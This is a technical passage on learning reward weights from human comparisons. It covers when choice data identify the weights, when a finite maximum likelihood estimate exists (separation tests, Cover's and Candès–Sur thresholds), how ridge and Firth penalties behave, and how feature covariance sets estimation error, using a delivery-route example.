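Even when D has full rank, choices identify only the product µw, where µ is the scale parameter of the noise, because doubling w and halving µ leaves the choice probabilities unchanged. A fit of (−1, −0.5) therefore shows that distance counts twice as much as energy, but not how much the person cares about either.

Comparisons from several people can also show who answers more consistently. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) gives each expert a trust parameter that multiplies the reward gaps and is negative for someone who tends to pick the worse option. If the comparisons link all the trajectories, they determine the rewards and trust parameters up to a nonzero scale factor and an added constant. The scale factor can be negative because reversing the signs of all the rewards and trust parameters leaves every probability unchanged. Comparisons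 alone therefore cannot show which experts to believe, so the method relies on most experts being reliable to settle the sign.

Absolute judgements can supply the missing scale. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) uses normally distributed noise whose standard deviation can differ between responses, and proves that comparisons alone do not determine the means and standard deviations. It adds two fixed thresholds and uses the probability that a response's noisy reward exceeds each one. Each probability gives the distance from the mean to a threshold in standard deviations, so the two together determine the response's mean and standard deviation.

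A convention about the rewards can also set the scale. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026) estimates the utilities of outcomes, and a decision-maker's sensitivity to them, from choices between lotteries. The features are the probabilities of the outcomes, which add up to 1, so with three outcomes D can have rank 2 at most. Once a convention fixes the endpoints of the utility scale, rank 2 is enough to identify both the sensitivity and the remaining utility. The paper checks that its 15 lotteries give rank 2 when the first is subtracted from the others.

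Noise in a person's choices is useful because someone who always chose the better option would reveal only an ordering. Knox and colleagues give an example in which an ordering is not enough. An agent can take a safe action with reward 0 or a gamble that wins r or loses 10 with equal chance, so the gamble is better on average only if r exceeds 10. Noiseless comparisons of the three outcomes rank the win first, the safe outcome second and the loss last whether r is 9 or 11, so they cannot determine which action is better.

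Logit noise makes the two cases distinguishable in principle, but saturation makes them hard to tell apart in practice. A person would prefer the safe outcome to the win about once in 8,100 answers if r = 9 and once in 60,000 if r = 11. If the person were ten times noisier, so that every reward gap were a tenth as large, they would choose the win 71% of the time in the first case and 75% in the second, and a thousand answers would usually be enough to distinguish the two.

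### One free score per trajectory

Many ranking models give each item its own score instead of using features. This is equivalent to the linear model with one indicator feature per trajectory. Each row of D then contains one 1 and one −1, with zeros elsewhere, and Dv = 0 means that v has equal entries for any two trajectories that appear together in a set.

The comparisons define a graph with a point for each trajectory and a line between any two that appear in the same set. The null directions of D are the vectors that are constant on each connected piece of the graph, so the rank of D is the number of trajectories minus the number of pieces. If the graph is connected, the only null direction adds the same constant to every score, and requiring the scores to sum to zero removes it.

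The delivery example has five distinct routes, because the standard route belongs to both sets. This shared route connects the sets, so the answers determine all five scores up to a common constant. If the sets had no route in common, there would be six routes in two unconnected groups, and the answers would not determine how scores in set A compare with scores in set B. The two-feature model doesn't need a shared route, since the same w applies in both sets. Connectedness is also not enough to determine w, because set A is connected on its own and does not determine it.

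Maystre and Grossglauser (2017), in *ChoiceRank*, apply the score model to clicks on web pages, where the links on a page form a comparison set. They prove that if these sets do not connect all the pages, the data cannot determine the scores, whatever readers click. In one of their examples, readers can get from any page to any other, but two pages never appear as alternatives to any of the rest, so the data cannot link those two pages' scores to the others.

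Zhu and colleagues extend the sum constraint to general features, requiring the weights to sum to zero so that they are identifiable. This works if raising every weight equally is the only null direction, as it is for indicator features on a connected graph. In the delivery example, w₁ + w₂ = 0 rules out the trial weights (−0.5, −0.5) and makes the three routes in set A equally good. The lowest loss is 579 without the constraint and 659 with it, the same as with zero weights. With set A alone, the constraint fixes the sum of the weights, which the data already determine, and leaves their difference undetermined.

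A valid set of constraints has one constraint for each independent null direction and excludes every nonzero null vector. The natural choice is to make w orthogonal to every null direction. *Optimal Design for Multinomial Logit Model with Applications to Best Assortment Identification* (2026) does this by projecting the weights onto the span of the feature differences, since the choice probabilities depend only on this projection. The paper's span includes differences between all pairs of items in the catalogue, but for a given dataset, only pairs that appeared in the same set count.

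### Scores and features together

Some models combine free scores with features. *Statistical ranking with dynamic covariates* (Dong, Han and colleagues, 2024) gives item j in comparison e the reward uⱼ + X(e,j)·v, where uⱼ is the item's own score and the covariates X can change from one comparison to the next. In tennis, uⱼ is a player's underlying ability and X might include their age at the time of the match. In reward learning, uⱼ could be the score of a stored trajectory and X its position on the screen.

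To test identifiability, Dong and colleagues choose a reference item in each comparison and subtract it from the others. Each difference becomes one row of a matrix with two blocks. The first block records which two items the row compares, and the second contains their covariate difference. With n items, d covariates and scores that sum to zero, the model is identifiable exactly when the matrix has rank n + d − 1. This requires three things:

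- The comparison graph is connected.
- The covariate differences have rank d.
- No nonzero combination of the covariates produces differences that the free scores could also produce.

Three trajectories compared in pairs illustrate the last requirement. Score differences always add up to zero around the loop from 1 to 2 to 3 and back to 1. Suppose the covariate is 1 for the trajectory at the top of the screen and 0 for the one below it, and that trajectory 1 appears above 2, 2 above 3, and 3 above 1. The covariate then falls by 1 at each step, for a total of −3 around the loop. No set of scores can produce these differences, so the data can separate the effect of screen position from the quality of the trajectories.

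If a feature has a fixed value for each trajectory, its differences add up to zero around any loop of comparisons, so its weight cannot be determined alongside free scores. Dong and colleagues prove that adding fixed covariates to free scores does not improve the maximum likelihood, because changes in the scores can offset any value of v. One remedy is to require the scores to be orthogonal to the covariates. The estimate of v then equals the coefficients from a least-squares regression of the unrestricted scores on the covariates. Trajectory features are usually fixed, so either w accounts for the whole reward or it only summarizes scores that the comparisons determine without it.

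### More features than comparisons

A designer who does not know which features matter may list thousands of them. Once the number of features d exceeds the number of independent differences, D cannot have rank d, so the comparisons alone cannot determine the weights. *High-dimensional covariate-assisted ranking* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives conditions under which the weights are identifiable again if at most s of the covariate weights are nonzero.

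Two weight vectors with at most s nonzero entries each can differ in at most 2s entries. For a linear reward, sparse weights are therefore identifiable exactly when no null direction has 2s or fewer nonzero entries. Equivalently, D must have a Kruskal rank of at least 2s, which means that every 2s columns are linearly independent. Liu and colleagues prove the corresponding result for the model with free scores. The comparison graph must be connected, and the covariate differences must have a Kruskal rank of at least 2s once everything the scores could explain is removed.

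This condition can hold with far more features than comparisons, but it fails when two features are duplicates. In set A the distance and energy columns are identical, so the Kruskal rank is 1. Even if we assume that only one of the two features matters, we can't determine which, because the weights (−1, 0) and (0, −1) predict the same choices. Checking the condition directly is also impractical, because with 2,879 covariates and s = 10 there are more than 10⁵⁰ groups of 20 columns. Liu and colleagues note that it typically holds when the covariates vary randomly.

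To find the sparse weights, they minimize the average negative log-likelihood plus λ times the sum of the absolute values of the covariate weights. This ℓ1 penalty sets many weights to exactly zero and does not apply to the free scores. Under their assumptions, the estimate very probably exists, is unique and gives no weight to irrelevant covariates. It also gives nonzero weight to all the relevant ones if their true weights are large enough. These guarantees need more than identifiability. In particular, the irrelevant covariates must not be too predictable from the relevant ones, which is a problem for any design with near-duplicate features.

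The error bound is the larger of two terms. The first is proportional to √(s log(n + d)/N) for N comparisons, so adding irrelevant candidate covariates increases it only slightly. The second comes from estimating n scores at the same time. In simulations with 1,000 covariates, the method almost never included an irrelevant one. When it failed to recover the exact set of relevant covariates, it had nearly always missed a weak one.

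Liu and colleagues also fitted the model to 1,114 Hong Kong horse races with 1,796 horses and 2,879 covariates. On held-out races, the penalized model picked the winner 19.2% of the time, against 16.6% for scores alone and 16.2% for a fit with all the covariates. These percentages are consistent with a test set of 229 races, in which case the penalized model would have picked six more winners than scores alone. Even a larger gain would not show that the method had chosen the right covariates, since correlated ones can predict almost equally well.

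### What a singular covariance leaves open

When D has rank below d, the data still determine some reward differences. If Φₐ − Φ_b is a linear combination of the rows of D, then w·(Φₐ − Φ_b) is the same combination of log odds, so the choice probabilities determine it. Otherwise, some null direction v of D has v·(Φₐ − Φ_b) ≠ 0, and adding a multiple of v to the weights can give the reward difference any value, positive or negative, without changing the fit.

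With set A alone, the data determine w₁ + w₂. This is enough to show that a new detour with features (3, 3) has three times the short detour's reward, both measured relative to the standard route. But the longer, flatter route (0.1, −0.1) could still be better or worse than the standard route.

Fitting software may not reveal the gap. Every gradient is a combination of within-set differences, so gradient descent never moves the weights along a null direction. If it starts from zero and uses only set A, it returns weights of about (−0.5, −0.5). These weights are equal only because of the starting point, but a reader could mistake them for evidence that distance and energy matter equally.

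The same test applies to policies, which are rules for choosing actions. Two policies differ in expected reward by w times the difference in their expected features. If all such differences lie in the span of the rows of D, the data determine the best policy even if they don't determine w.

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, state the general principle that a data source is good enough for a purpose if every reward that fits the data gives the same result for that purpose. They allow a separate reward for every transition (a state, an action and the next state), which amounts to one feature per transition. They assume unlimited answers about every possible pair, with logit noise of known scale.

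Under these assumptions, comparisons of trajectory fragments determine the reward of every possible transition. Skalse and colleagues allow fragments of different lengths, including a single step against no steps, and such comparisons reveal a constant added to every step's reward. Knox and colleagues compare fragments of equal length, so they cannot detect that constant.

Comparisons of complete trajectories determine less. They leave open the reward on transitions that the agent can never reach, and any shaping term whose potential is the same in every start state. Neither ambiguity affects the choice of a policy in that environment, since potential-based shaping never changes which policies are optimal. Skalse and colleagues take the discount factor as given. Knox and colleagues point out that comparisons of single steps, the usual case for language models, carry no information about the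 discount factor, although it can change which policy is best.

Using the reward in a new environment is riskier. Some data, such as demonstrations by an optimal agent, depend only on the expected future reward of each action, so they constrain a transition's reward only on average over the possible next states. Skalse and colleagues prove that, given only such data, an action's expected reward can take any value wherever the new environment's transition probabilities differ from the old ones. Comparisons of complete trajectories avoid this problem because people see the outcomes, but these comparisons still do not determine the reward for transitions reachable only in the new environment.

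For a linear reward, the designer can check whether the feature differences among policies in the new environment lie in the span of the rows of D. Suppose a delivery robot learns from set A alone in a flat town, where energy use always rises with distance. In a hilly town it would have to choose between short steep routes and long flat ones, and its data would not determine which to prefer.

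## When a finite estimate exists, and what penalties do when it does not

The rank condition depends only on which trajectories people compare. Whether a finite maximum likelihood estimate exists also depends on which ones they choose, and it may not exist even when D has full rank. Suppose that in the delivery example all 300 picks in set A go to the long detour (2, 2), while the picks in set B still split evenly. Let s = w₁ + w₂, so that the rewards in set A are 0, s and 2s. The loss from set A is then 300 · log(1 + e^(−s) + e^(−2s)).

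| s | Loss from set A | Predicted share of the long detour |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 329.6 | 33.3% |
| 1 | 122.3 | 66.5% |
| 2 | 42.9 | 86.7% |
| 5 | 2.0 | 99.3% |
| 10 | 0.01 | 99.995% |

The loss falls with every increase in s, so no finite s minimizes it. Set B keeps w₁ − w₂ at zero, so the two weights grow together without limit.

Fitting software still returns finite weights when no finite estimate exists. A program that stops when the slope of the loss falls below 10⁻⁴ returns about (7.5, 7.5), and one with a tolerance of 10⁻⁸ returns about (12, 12). *The Geometry of Existence and Uniqueness of Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (Sablica, Hornik and Rusch, 2026) lists enormous coefficients, a singular Hessian, and enormous or missing standard errors as the usual symptoms. Analysts tend to blame these on the optimizer or its starting values.

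A single dissenting pick makes the estimate finite. If one of the 300 picks goes to the standard route, the fitted weights are about (2.5, 2.5).

The weights diverge only when some weight vector can reproduce the answers, so perfectly consistent answers can still give a finite estimate. Suppose all 300 picks go to the short detour (1, 1). The chosen features then add up to (300, 300), which is what zero weights predict, so the estimate is w = 0. This estimate predicts that people will pick each route a third of the time, which is badly wrong, but no linear reward can rank the short detour first because it is the middle of three points on a line.

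### The exact condition

A choice difference δ is the feature vector of the chosen alternative minus that of a rejected one. A pick from K trajectories gives K − 1 choice differences. A full ranking gives one for every pair, but Sablica and colleagues note that the K − 1 differences between neighbours in the ranking are enough, since the others are sums of these.

A finite and unique estimate exists exactly when, for every nonzero weight vector v, at least one rejected alternative scores higher than the chosen one, so that v·δ < 0 for that choice difference δ. If this condition fails for some nonzero v, the data are separated.

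The loss for one pick is log[1 + Σ exp(−w·δ)], where the sum runs over the rejected alternatives. The proof follows this loss along a ray.

1. Suppose the data are separated, so that some nonzero v has v·δ ≥ 0 for every choice difference. Moving from w to w + tv multiplies each exponential by exp(−t v·δ), which is at most 1 for positive t. The loss therefore never rises along the ray, wherever it starts.
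2. If v·δ is positive for at least one choice difference, the loss falls all the way along the ray. Since this is true from every w, no w is a minimum.
3. If v·δ is zero for all of them, v is a null direction, so any minimum belongs to a whole line of minima.
4. Now suppose the data are not separated. For each v of unit length, the smallest v·δ is negative, and it changes continuously with v. The unit vectors form a closed and bounded set, so there is some c > 0 such that the smallest v·δ is never above −c.
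5. At w = tv the loss is then at least log(1 + e^(ct)), which exceeds ct. Beyond a distance of L(0)/c from the origin, the loss is higher than at w = 0. The search can therefore stay inside a closed ball, where a continuous function always has a minimum.
6. There is no null direction, so the curvature is positive in every direction and the minimum is unique.

The same argument works for rankings. The rank condition rules out only step 3, which is why it is necessary but not sufficient.

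Sablica and colleagues treat the failures in steps 2 and 3 separately. They look for v only within the span of the choice differences, where there are no null directions, so separation means that no finite estimate exists. Their proof assumes much less than the logit formula. The same choice differences determine whether a finite estimate exists when the noise is normal or correlated between alternatives, so switching from logit to another standard model does not produce a finite estimate from separated data. With bounded noise, however, a probability can reach 1 at a finite reward gap, so a finite estimate can exist even though the data are separated.

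An equivalent condition, which needs no search over v, is that the choice differences add up to zero when each is multiplied by some strictly positive number. At a finite estimate the gradient is zero, so Σ pδ = 0, and the fitted probabilities p of the rejected alternatives are such multipliers. When everyone picks the long detour from set A, the choice differences are (1, 1) and (2, 2), and no positive multipliers make them add up to zero. When everyone picks the short detour, the differences are (1, 1) and (−1, −1), which already add up to zero.

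### Earlier versions of the theorem

McFadden's 1974 paper on conditional logit gave a condition of this kind for models with features, though Albert and Anderson (1984), on logistic regression, is better known. Candès and Sur (2018) summarize the three cases for two outcomes in *The Phase Transition for the Existence of the Maximum Likelihood Estimate*. In complete separation, some v has v·δ > 0 for every choice difference δ. In quasi-complete separation, some v has v·δ ≥ 0 for every choice difference, with equality for some of them. A finite estimate exists only in the remaining case, overlap.

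The two kinds of separation leave different amounts of information. With complete separation, the loss can come as close to zero as we like. The delivery example with all picks on the long detour is quasi-complete, because v = (1, 1) scores all three routes in set B equally. The loss falls towards 329.6, the contribution of set B, and the estimate of w₁ − w₂ stays finite, at zero. We can still estimate the reward of the longer but flatter route relative to the standard one, but the data set no upper limit on how strongly people prefer the long detour.

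For paired comparisons with one free score per item, Ford's 1957 theorem says that the estimate exists and is unique exactly when, however the items are split into two groups, some item in the first group beats some item in the second (as stated by Fang and colleagues). Hunter extended this to Plackett-Luce rankings in 2004. *Modelling time-varying rankings with autoregressive and score-driven dynamics* (Holý and Zouhar, 2022) gives the simplest violation, an item that always ranks first and so has an infinite estimated score.

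Ford's condition is the general condition applied to scores. If v is 1 on a group of items and 0 elsewhere, a rejected item scores higher than the chosen one only if somebody chose an item outside the group over one inside it. Conversely, if v is any vector of scores that are not all equal, Ford's condition implies that some item outside the group with the highest score beat one inside it, which gives v·δ < 0.

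For the same answers, whether a finite estimate exists can therefore depend on whether the model uses features or free scores. If everyone picks the short detour in set A, the detour's free score is infinite because it never loses, but the linear reward has the finite estimate w = 0.

Dong and colleagues prove the corresponding theorem for rankings with both free scores and covariates. A unique finite estimate exists exactly when, for every nonzero combination of scores and covariate weights (with scores that sum to zero), some item ranks above another that has a higher predicted reward. A designer cannot check this before seeing the rankings, so the paper also gives conditions on the design under which it holds with high probability. These conditions require the comparison graph to be sufficiently well connected and the covariate differences not to fall too heavily on one side of any direction.

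### Testing for separation with a linear program

A linear program maximizes a linear function subject to linear inequalities, and standard software solves large ones quickly. Candès and Sur use one to test for separation in pairwise data, and it carries over directly to choice differences:

maximize Σ v·δ, subject to v·δ ≥ 0 for every choice difference and −1 ≤ vₖ ≤ 1 for every entry of v.

The vector v = 0 always satisfies the constraints, so the maximum is at least zero. If it is positive, the solution v is a separating direction and no finite estimate exists. If it is zero, a finite estimate exists but may not be unique, because null directions also give v·δ = 0 everywhere. Uniqueness also requires D to have rank d, which must be checked separately. The limits on the entries of v keep the maximum finite. Sablica and colleagues also give a version without these limits, in which the maximum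 is either zero or infinite.

Repeated answers add no new constraints, so the 600 picks in the delivery example need at most 12 constraints. When every pick in set A is the long detour, set A requires v₁ + v₂ ≥ 0. Set B has choice differences of both signs, so it requires v₁ = v₂. The solution is v = (1, 1), and the maximum is 6 if each distinct choice difference counts once. A single pick of the standard route in set A adds the constraint v₁ + v₂ ≤ 0, which reduces the maximum to zero.

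A variant of the program can identify the observations and model terms that cause the separation. Collecting more answers can end separation but can never create it, provided that the differences already span all d dimensions. So if a subset of the answers passes both tests, the full dataset has a finite estimate.

### How many comparisons are enough when answers are random

In 1965 Thomas Cover worked out how often separation happens by chance in N pairwise comparisons when the answers are coin flips and the feature differences are in general position (any d of them are linearly independent).

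Each comparison defines a hyperplane in the space of weights, where the two trajectories have equal reward. Weights on opposite sides of the hyperplane predict opposite answers. The N hyperplanes divide the space into regions, and all the weights in a region predict the same N answers. The number of separable answer patterns, C(N, d), is therefore the number of regions.

A new hyperplane cuts in two every region that it crosses. It has d − 1 dimensions, and the N earlier hyperplanes divide it into C(N, d − 1) pieces, one for each region crossed. Hence C(N + 1, d) = C(N, d) + C(N, d − 1), with C(1, d) = 2 and C(N, 1) = 2. With two features, for example, N lines through the origin make 2N regions. Repeated use of the rule leads to the formula in *Understanding the Nature of Generative AI as Threshold Logic in High-Dimensional Space* (2026):

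C(N, d) = 2 · Σ (N−1 choose k), summed over k from 0 to d − 1.

There are 2^N equally likely answer patterns. Dividing by this number shows that the probability of separation equals the probability of at most d − 1 heads in N − 1 tosses of a fair coin. For 10 features this gives:

| Comparisons | Probability of separation |
|---|---|
| 10 | 100% |
| 15 | 91% |
| 20 | 50% |
| 30 | 3.1% |
| 40 | 0.05% |

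When the number of comparisons N is no greater than the number of features d, every set of answers, even a random one, has a weight vector that reproduces it. For random answers, the probability that such a vector exists is exactly one half at N = 2d. *Machine learning with neural networks* (2019) describes how the drop in this probability becomes a sharp threshold at that point as d grows.

### Informative answers make separation more likely

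People's answers usually depend on the features, which makes them easier for a weight vector to reproduce. Candès and Sur calculate how far this moves the threshold when the feature differences follow a normal distribution. Let γ be the standard deviation of the true reward gap between the two trajectories. As N and d grow with a fixed ratio, the probability that a finite estimate exists tends to 1 if d/N < h(γ) and to 0 if d/N > h(γ), where

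h(γ) = min over t of E[max(tV − Z, 0)²].

Here X is a standard normal variable representing the reward gap divided by γ. The answer Y is +1 with probability 1/(1 + e^(−γX)) and −1 otherwise. V is the product YX, and Z is a standard normal variable independent of V. When γ = 0, V is also standard normal, the expectation is (t² + 1)/2, and the minimum is 1/2, which agrees with Cover's result. Numerically, the minimum is about 0.345 for γ = 2 and 0.185 for γ = 5, so a finite estimate needs about 2.9 comparisons per feature when γ = 2 and 5.4 when γ = 5. In simulations with 4,000 observations, the boundary between datasets with and without a finite estimate closely followed the predicted curve.

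If the covariance of the features has full rank, it matters here only through γ. Any invertible change of coordinates maps one separating direction to another, so nearly collinear features do not cause separation by themselves. In the delivery example, stretching set B to the size of set A would reduce κ from 100 to 1 without changing whether a given set of answers is separated.

A tendency to choose whichever trajectory appears first acts as an intercept in the model and also moves the threshold. If the answers do not depend on the features and people choose the first trajectory 90% of the time, Candès and Sur put the threshold at d/N = 0.255, or almost four comparisons per feature. *The existence of maximum likelihood estimate* (2019) proves that similar thresholds exist for other models of binary choice and for elliptical distributions, a family that includes the normal.

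*Finite-sample performance of the maximum likelihood estimator in logistic regression* (Chardon, Lerasle and Mourtada, 2024) gives a version for finite samples. It assumes that the differences are normally distributed and rescaled to have unit variance in every direction. Let B be the larger of e and the length of the true weight vector. A finite estimate exists with probability at least 1 − e^(−t) once N exceeds a constant times B(d + t), and this cannot be improved except for the constant. The number of comparisons needed therefore grows in proportion to the strength of the preferences, which is surprisingly slow given how quickly saturation makes choices predictable. This is probably because normally distributed differences include many near-ties, and people's inconsistent answers to these are enough to prevent separation.

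Chardon and colleagues point out that if a small set of fixed questions contains no near-ties, the required sample can grow exponentially with B. In the delivery example with true weights of (−2.5, −2.5), each pick from set A is the standard route with probability 0.9933, so all 300 picks are the standard route with probability 0.13. With weights of (−3.5, −3.5), the probability for all 300 rises to 0.76, so most datasets would have no finite estimate, even though the true weights are moderate and the design has full rank.

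These thresholds are for two alternatives. Tan and Bellec (2023), in *Multinomial Logistic Regression*, list the exact threshold for three or more classes as an open problem. *Learning Gaussian Mixtures with Generalised Linear Models* (2021) finds a similar transition when the data come from several normally distributed clusters. Both papers study models with one feature vector per observation and separate weights for each class. In reward learning, each trajectory in a comparison set has its own feature vector, and all trajectories share a single w. Solving the open problem would therefore not directly show how many picks from sets of three or more trajectories are enough.

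### Bounding the length of the weights

When the data are separated, the answers put no upper limit on how strong some preference is. The remedies below add one from outside the data.

One option is to minimize the loss only over weights of length at most B, as Zhu and colleagues do in their theorems. A minimum always exists because the allowed weights form a closed ball. If the data are separated, the minimum lies on the boundary, since from any interior point a step in the separating direction would reduce the loss. For example, if every pick in set A is the long detour, the fitted weights are (0.71B, 0.71B). Their length is set by the bound, so it does not measure the strength of the preference.

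When the ordinary estimate exists, is unique and has length below B, the bound has no effect. Otherwise it pulls the estimate inwards. The bound also does not guarantee a unique estimate. For example, with set A alone and the original picks, every w with w₁ + w₂ = −1 fits equally well, and a ball with B = 1 contains a segment of these weights.

Theoretical guarantees for bounded fits can be weak. Let R be the greatest length of a feature difference. Chardon and colleagues cite a lower bound showing that, for the least favourable designs, the expected excess loss per answer shrinks no faster than BR/√N until N is exponentially large in BR. In ordinary large samples, it shrinks like d/N.

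A designer who knows the signs of some weights, for example that people never like extra distance for its own sake, can also restrict the estimates to those signs. A separating direction then rules out a finite estimate only if it satisfies the same restriction. *Phase transitions for the existence of unregularized M-estimators in single index models* (2025) describes an extension of the Candès-Sur threshold to such constraints.

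### Ridge penalties and Gaussian priors

The ridge penalty adds (λ/2)‖w‖² to the loss, where ‖w‖ is the length of w. The penalized loss grows without limit in every direction and has curvature of at least λ everywhere, so it always has exactly one minimum. That minimum is the most probable w given the data, under a Gaussian prior in which the weights are independent, each with mean zero and variance 1/λ.

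How much the penalty shrinks the weights depends on the curvature. Near an ordinary estimate ŵ, the loss along an eigenvector with curvature h is approximately (h/2)(w − ŵ)² plus a constant. Adding (λ/2)w² moves the minimum to ŵ · h/(h + λ). With λ = 4 and the curvatures of the original delivery data at zero weights, the effects are:

| Direction | Curvature without penalty | Curvature with penalty | Share of the estimate kept |
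|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 400 | 404 | 99% |
| (1, −1) | 4 | 8 | 50% |

The condition number falls from 100 to about 50. The penalty barely changes the sum of the weights, but it halves their difference. If the ordinary estimate were (−0.8, −0.2), distance would count four times as much as energy. The penalized estimate would be about (−0.64, −0.34), and distance would count slightly less than twice as much. Someone who reads the ratio of the weights as a trade-off between distance and energy would get a seriously wrong answer, although the predictions for set A would hardly change.

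The penalty can still reduce the expected squared error despite its bias. Along the unit vector in the weak direction, the ordinary estimate has a variance of about 0.25. If the true weights are (−0.8, −0.2), the penalty adds a squared bias of about 0.045 but reduces the variance to about 0.063, so the expected squared error falls from 0.25 to 0.11. If the true weights differed by enough, the added squared bias would exceed the reduction in variance.

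When the data are separated, there is no ordinary estimate to shrink, and λ determines the size of the weights. With every pick in set A on the long detour, the results are:

| λ | Fitted weights | Predicted share of the long detour |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | (1.9, 1.9) | 97.6% |
| 0.4 | (2.8, 2.8) | 99.6% |
| 0.04 | (3.8, 3.8) | 99.95% |

Reducing λ by a factor of 100 doubles the weights but barely changes the predictions for set A. The choice of λ matters more for new routes whose rewards are close together. The predicted probability of choosing a route with features (0.2, 0.2) over the standard one is 68% in the first row and 82% in the last.

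### Firth's penalty

David Firth's penalty, which is equivalent to a Jeffreys prior, adds half the log-determinant of the information matrix to the log-likelihood. The determinant is the product of the curvatures, so it becomes small when choices are nearly certain. The penalty therefore counteracts the growth of the weights without an explicit λ.

In *Jeffreys-prior penalty, finiteness and shrinkage in binomial-response generalized linear models*, Kosmidis and Firth (2018) prove that estimates penalized with the Jeffreys prior are finite for a broad class of models with two outcomes, including logistic regression. In logistic regression, the penalty also reduces the bias of maximum likelihood in large samples. Like the other penalties, it moves the fitted probabilities towards equality. Repeated ordinary maximum likelihood fits to slightly adjusted data can produce the estimates.

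Their theorem does not cover picks from larger sets, but a short argument shows that the estimates are finite there too if D has full rank:

1. The curvature in the direction of w is the variance of the rewards under the choice probabilities, summed over answers and divided by ‖w‖².
2. In a set of K trajectories, let x be the amount by which a trajectory's reward falls below the best in the set. The variance is at most the sum of x²e^(−x) over the other K − 1 trajectories. Since x²e^(−x) never exceeds 0.55, the variance has a limit that does not depend on w.
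3. The curvature along w therefore goes to zero as ‖w‖ grows, while the other curvatures remain bounded. The determinant goes to zero and the penalized log-likelihood falls without limit, so its maximum is at a finite w.

The argument does not show that the maximum is unique. When every pick from set A is the long detour, the penalized weights are about (3.2, 3.2). Under these weights, the other two routes have a combined probability of about 1 in 600, as if half a pick out of 300 had gone to them.

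### Null directions and the choice of units

In a null direction, only the penalty determines the estimate. With set A alone, a weak ridge penalty divides the sum of −1 equally between the two weights, because equal weights have the smallest sum of squares. A Gaussian prior centred on (−1, 0) would instead give weights of about (−1, 0), with the same predictions for set A. An ℓ1 penalty does not give a unique estimate, because every split of −1 into two negative weights has the same sum of absolute values.

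Changing the units changes the ridge answer too. Suppose the analyst records energy in units one tenth as large, so every energy value is ten times as big. A tenth of the original weight on energy now has the same effect on the reward and incurs a much smaller penalty, so the ridge fit assigns nearly all of the effect to energy. Converted back to the original units, the weights are about (−0.01, −0.99). The longer but flatter route, which had the same reward as the standard one under the first fit, now has a reward about 0.1 higher, so a robot that maximized this reward would choose it because of the change of units.

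Ordinary maximum likelihood does not have this problem, because the weights adjust to the new units and every reward stays the same. Firth's penalty also avoids it, since rescaling a feature only multiplies the determinant by a constant. But if there is a null direction, the determinant is zero at every w, so the penalty is undefined until the analyst removes that direction. Penalizing the within-set variance of the rewards instead of the squared weights also avoids the dependence on units, but it leaves null directions undetermined and does not improve the condition number at zero weights.

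The same caution applies to free scores. Maystre and Grossglauser give each page's strength, the exponential of its score, a Gamma prior with shape parameter α > 1, and prove that a unique most probable set of strengths then exists for any network of pages. The prior adds α − 1 wins to every page's total in the likelihood and limits the overall scale of the strengths. If two groups of pages never appear as alternatives to each other, the method still puts all of them on one scale, but the prior alone determines how the groups compare.

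Analysts often choose λ by holding out some answers and checking which value predicts them best. This can work well for weak directions and for separated data. It cannot help with a null direction, because the weight in that direction does not affect the probability of held-out answers from the same comparison sets.

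## How feature covariance governs estimation error

Even a finite and unique estimate can be far from the true weights, and the likely error differs by direction. In large samples, the inverse of the information matrix gives the size of the likely error in each direction. Finite-sample guarantees have a similar structure but include a saturation factor that can be enormous.

### Standard errors in large samples

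Let w be the true weights, ŵ the maximum likelihood estimate and J the information matrix of the whole dataset at w. If the choice model is correct and the weights are identifiable, ŵ is approximately normal in large samples, with mean w and covariance J⁻¹. For single picks, the argument has three steps:

1. At the true weights, each answer contributes Φ̄(w) − Φᵢ to the gradient. This has mean zero, and its covariance is the covariance of the features under the choice probabilities, which is also the answer's Hessian. The total gradient g therefore has covariance J, and by the central limit theorem it is approximately normal.
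2. The gradient is zero at ŵ. Near w it changes almost linearly, at a rate given by J, so 0 ≈ g + J(ŵ − w), or ŵ − w ≈ −J⁻¹g.
3. The covariance of J⁻¹g is J⁻¹JJ⁻¹, which equals J⁻¹.

Along an eigenvector of J with eigenvalue h, the standard error is 1/√h. In the delivery example with zero weights, the eigenvalues are 400 along (1, 1) and 4 along (1, −1), so the standard errors are 0.05 and 0.5. At the trial weights (−0.5, −0.5), saturation reduces the first eigenvalue to 255, which raises the standard error along (1, 1) to 0.063.

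A table of separate coefficients would not show this difference. At the trial weights, each weight has a standard error of 0.36, so an estimate of −0.5 is not clearly different from zero. The sum of the weights is −1, with a standard error of only 0.09. The data therefore show clearly that people dislike routes that are longer and also use more energy, but give little information about which of the two matters more. Reducing the standard error along (1, −1) from 0.5 to 0.05 would require showing set B 30,000 times instead of 300.

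For a new route whose features differ from the standard route's by x, the standard error of the estimated reward gap between them is √(x·J⁻¹x). It is 0.27 for x = (3, 3) but 1.41 for x = (2, −2), although the second route's features are closer to the standard route's.

This theory keeps the number of weights fixed while the number of answers grows, so it does not cover models with one free score per trajectory if new trajectories keep arriving. Han and Xu (2023), in *A Unified Analysis of Likelihood-Based Estimators in the Plackett-Luce Model*, prove asymptotic normality for that case, with comparison sets of different sizes and an unevenly connected comparison graph. When sets contain more than two items, two items can share a substantial fraction of their comparisons no matter how many items there are, which correlates the estimates of their scores.

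### Bounds for finite samples

Normal approximations do not say how many answers are enough. Zhu and colleagues prove bounds that hold for any number of comparisons N, using these quantities:

- d is the number of features.
- L is the greatest length of a feature vector for one step.
- B is the greatest length allowed for the weights, both true and fitted.
- H is the number of steps in a trajectory.
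- δ is the probability that the bound fails.
- Σ is the average of xxᵀ over all compared pairs, where x is the feature difference of a pair.
- λ is any positive number, and I is the identity matrix.
- C is a constant that does not depend on the data.

They measure the error Δ = ŵ − w by its covariance-weighted length, ‖Δ‖_Σ = √(Δ·ΣΔ). For pairs, with probability at least 1 − δ,

‖Δ‖_(Σ+λI) ≤ C · √[(d + log(1/δ))/(γ²N) + λB²].

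The factor γ is a lower bound on p(1 − p), the curvature of a single comparison. The bounds for the other kinds of data have the same form:

| Data | First term under the root | γ |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs of single actions | (d + log(1/δ))/(γ²N) | 1/(2 + e^(2LB) + e^(−2LB)) |
| Rankings of K actions | K⁴(d + log(1/δ))/(γ²N) | e^(−4LB) |
| Pairs of whole trajectories | d·log(1/δ)/(γ²N) | 1/(2 + e^(2HLB) + e^(−2HLB)) |

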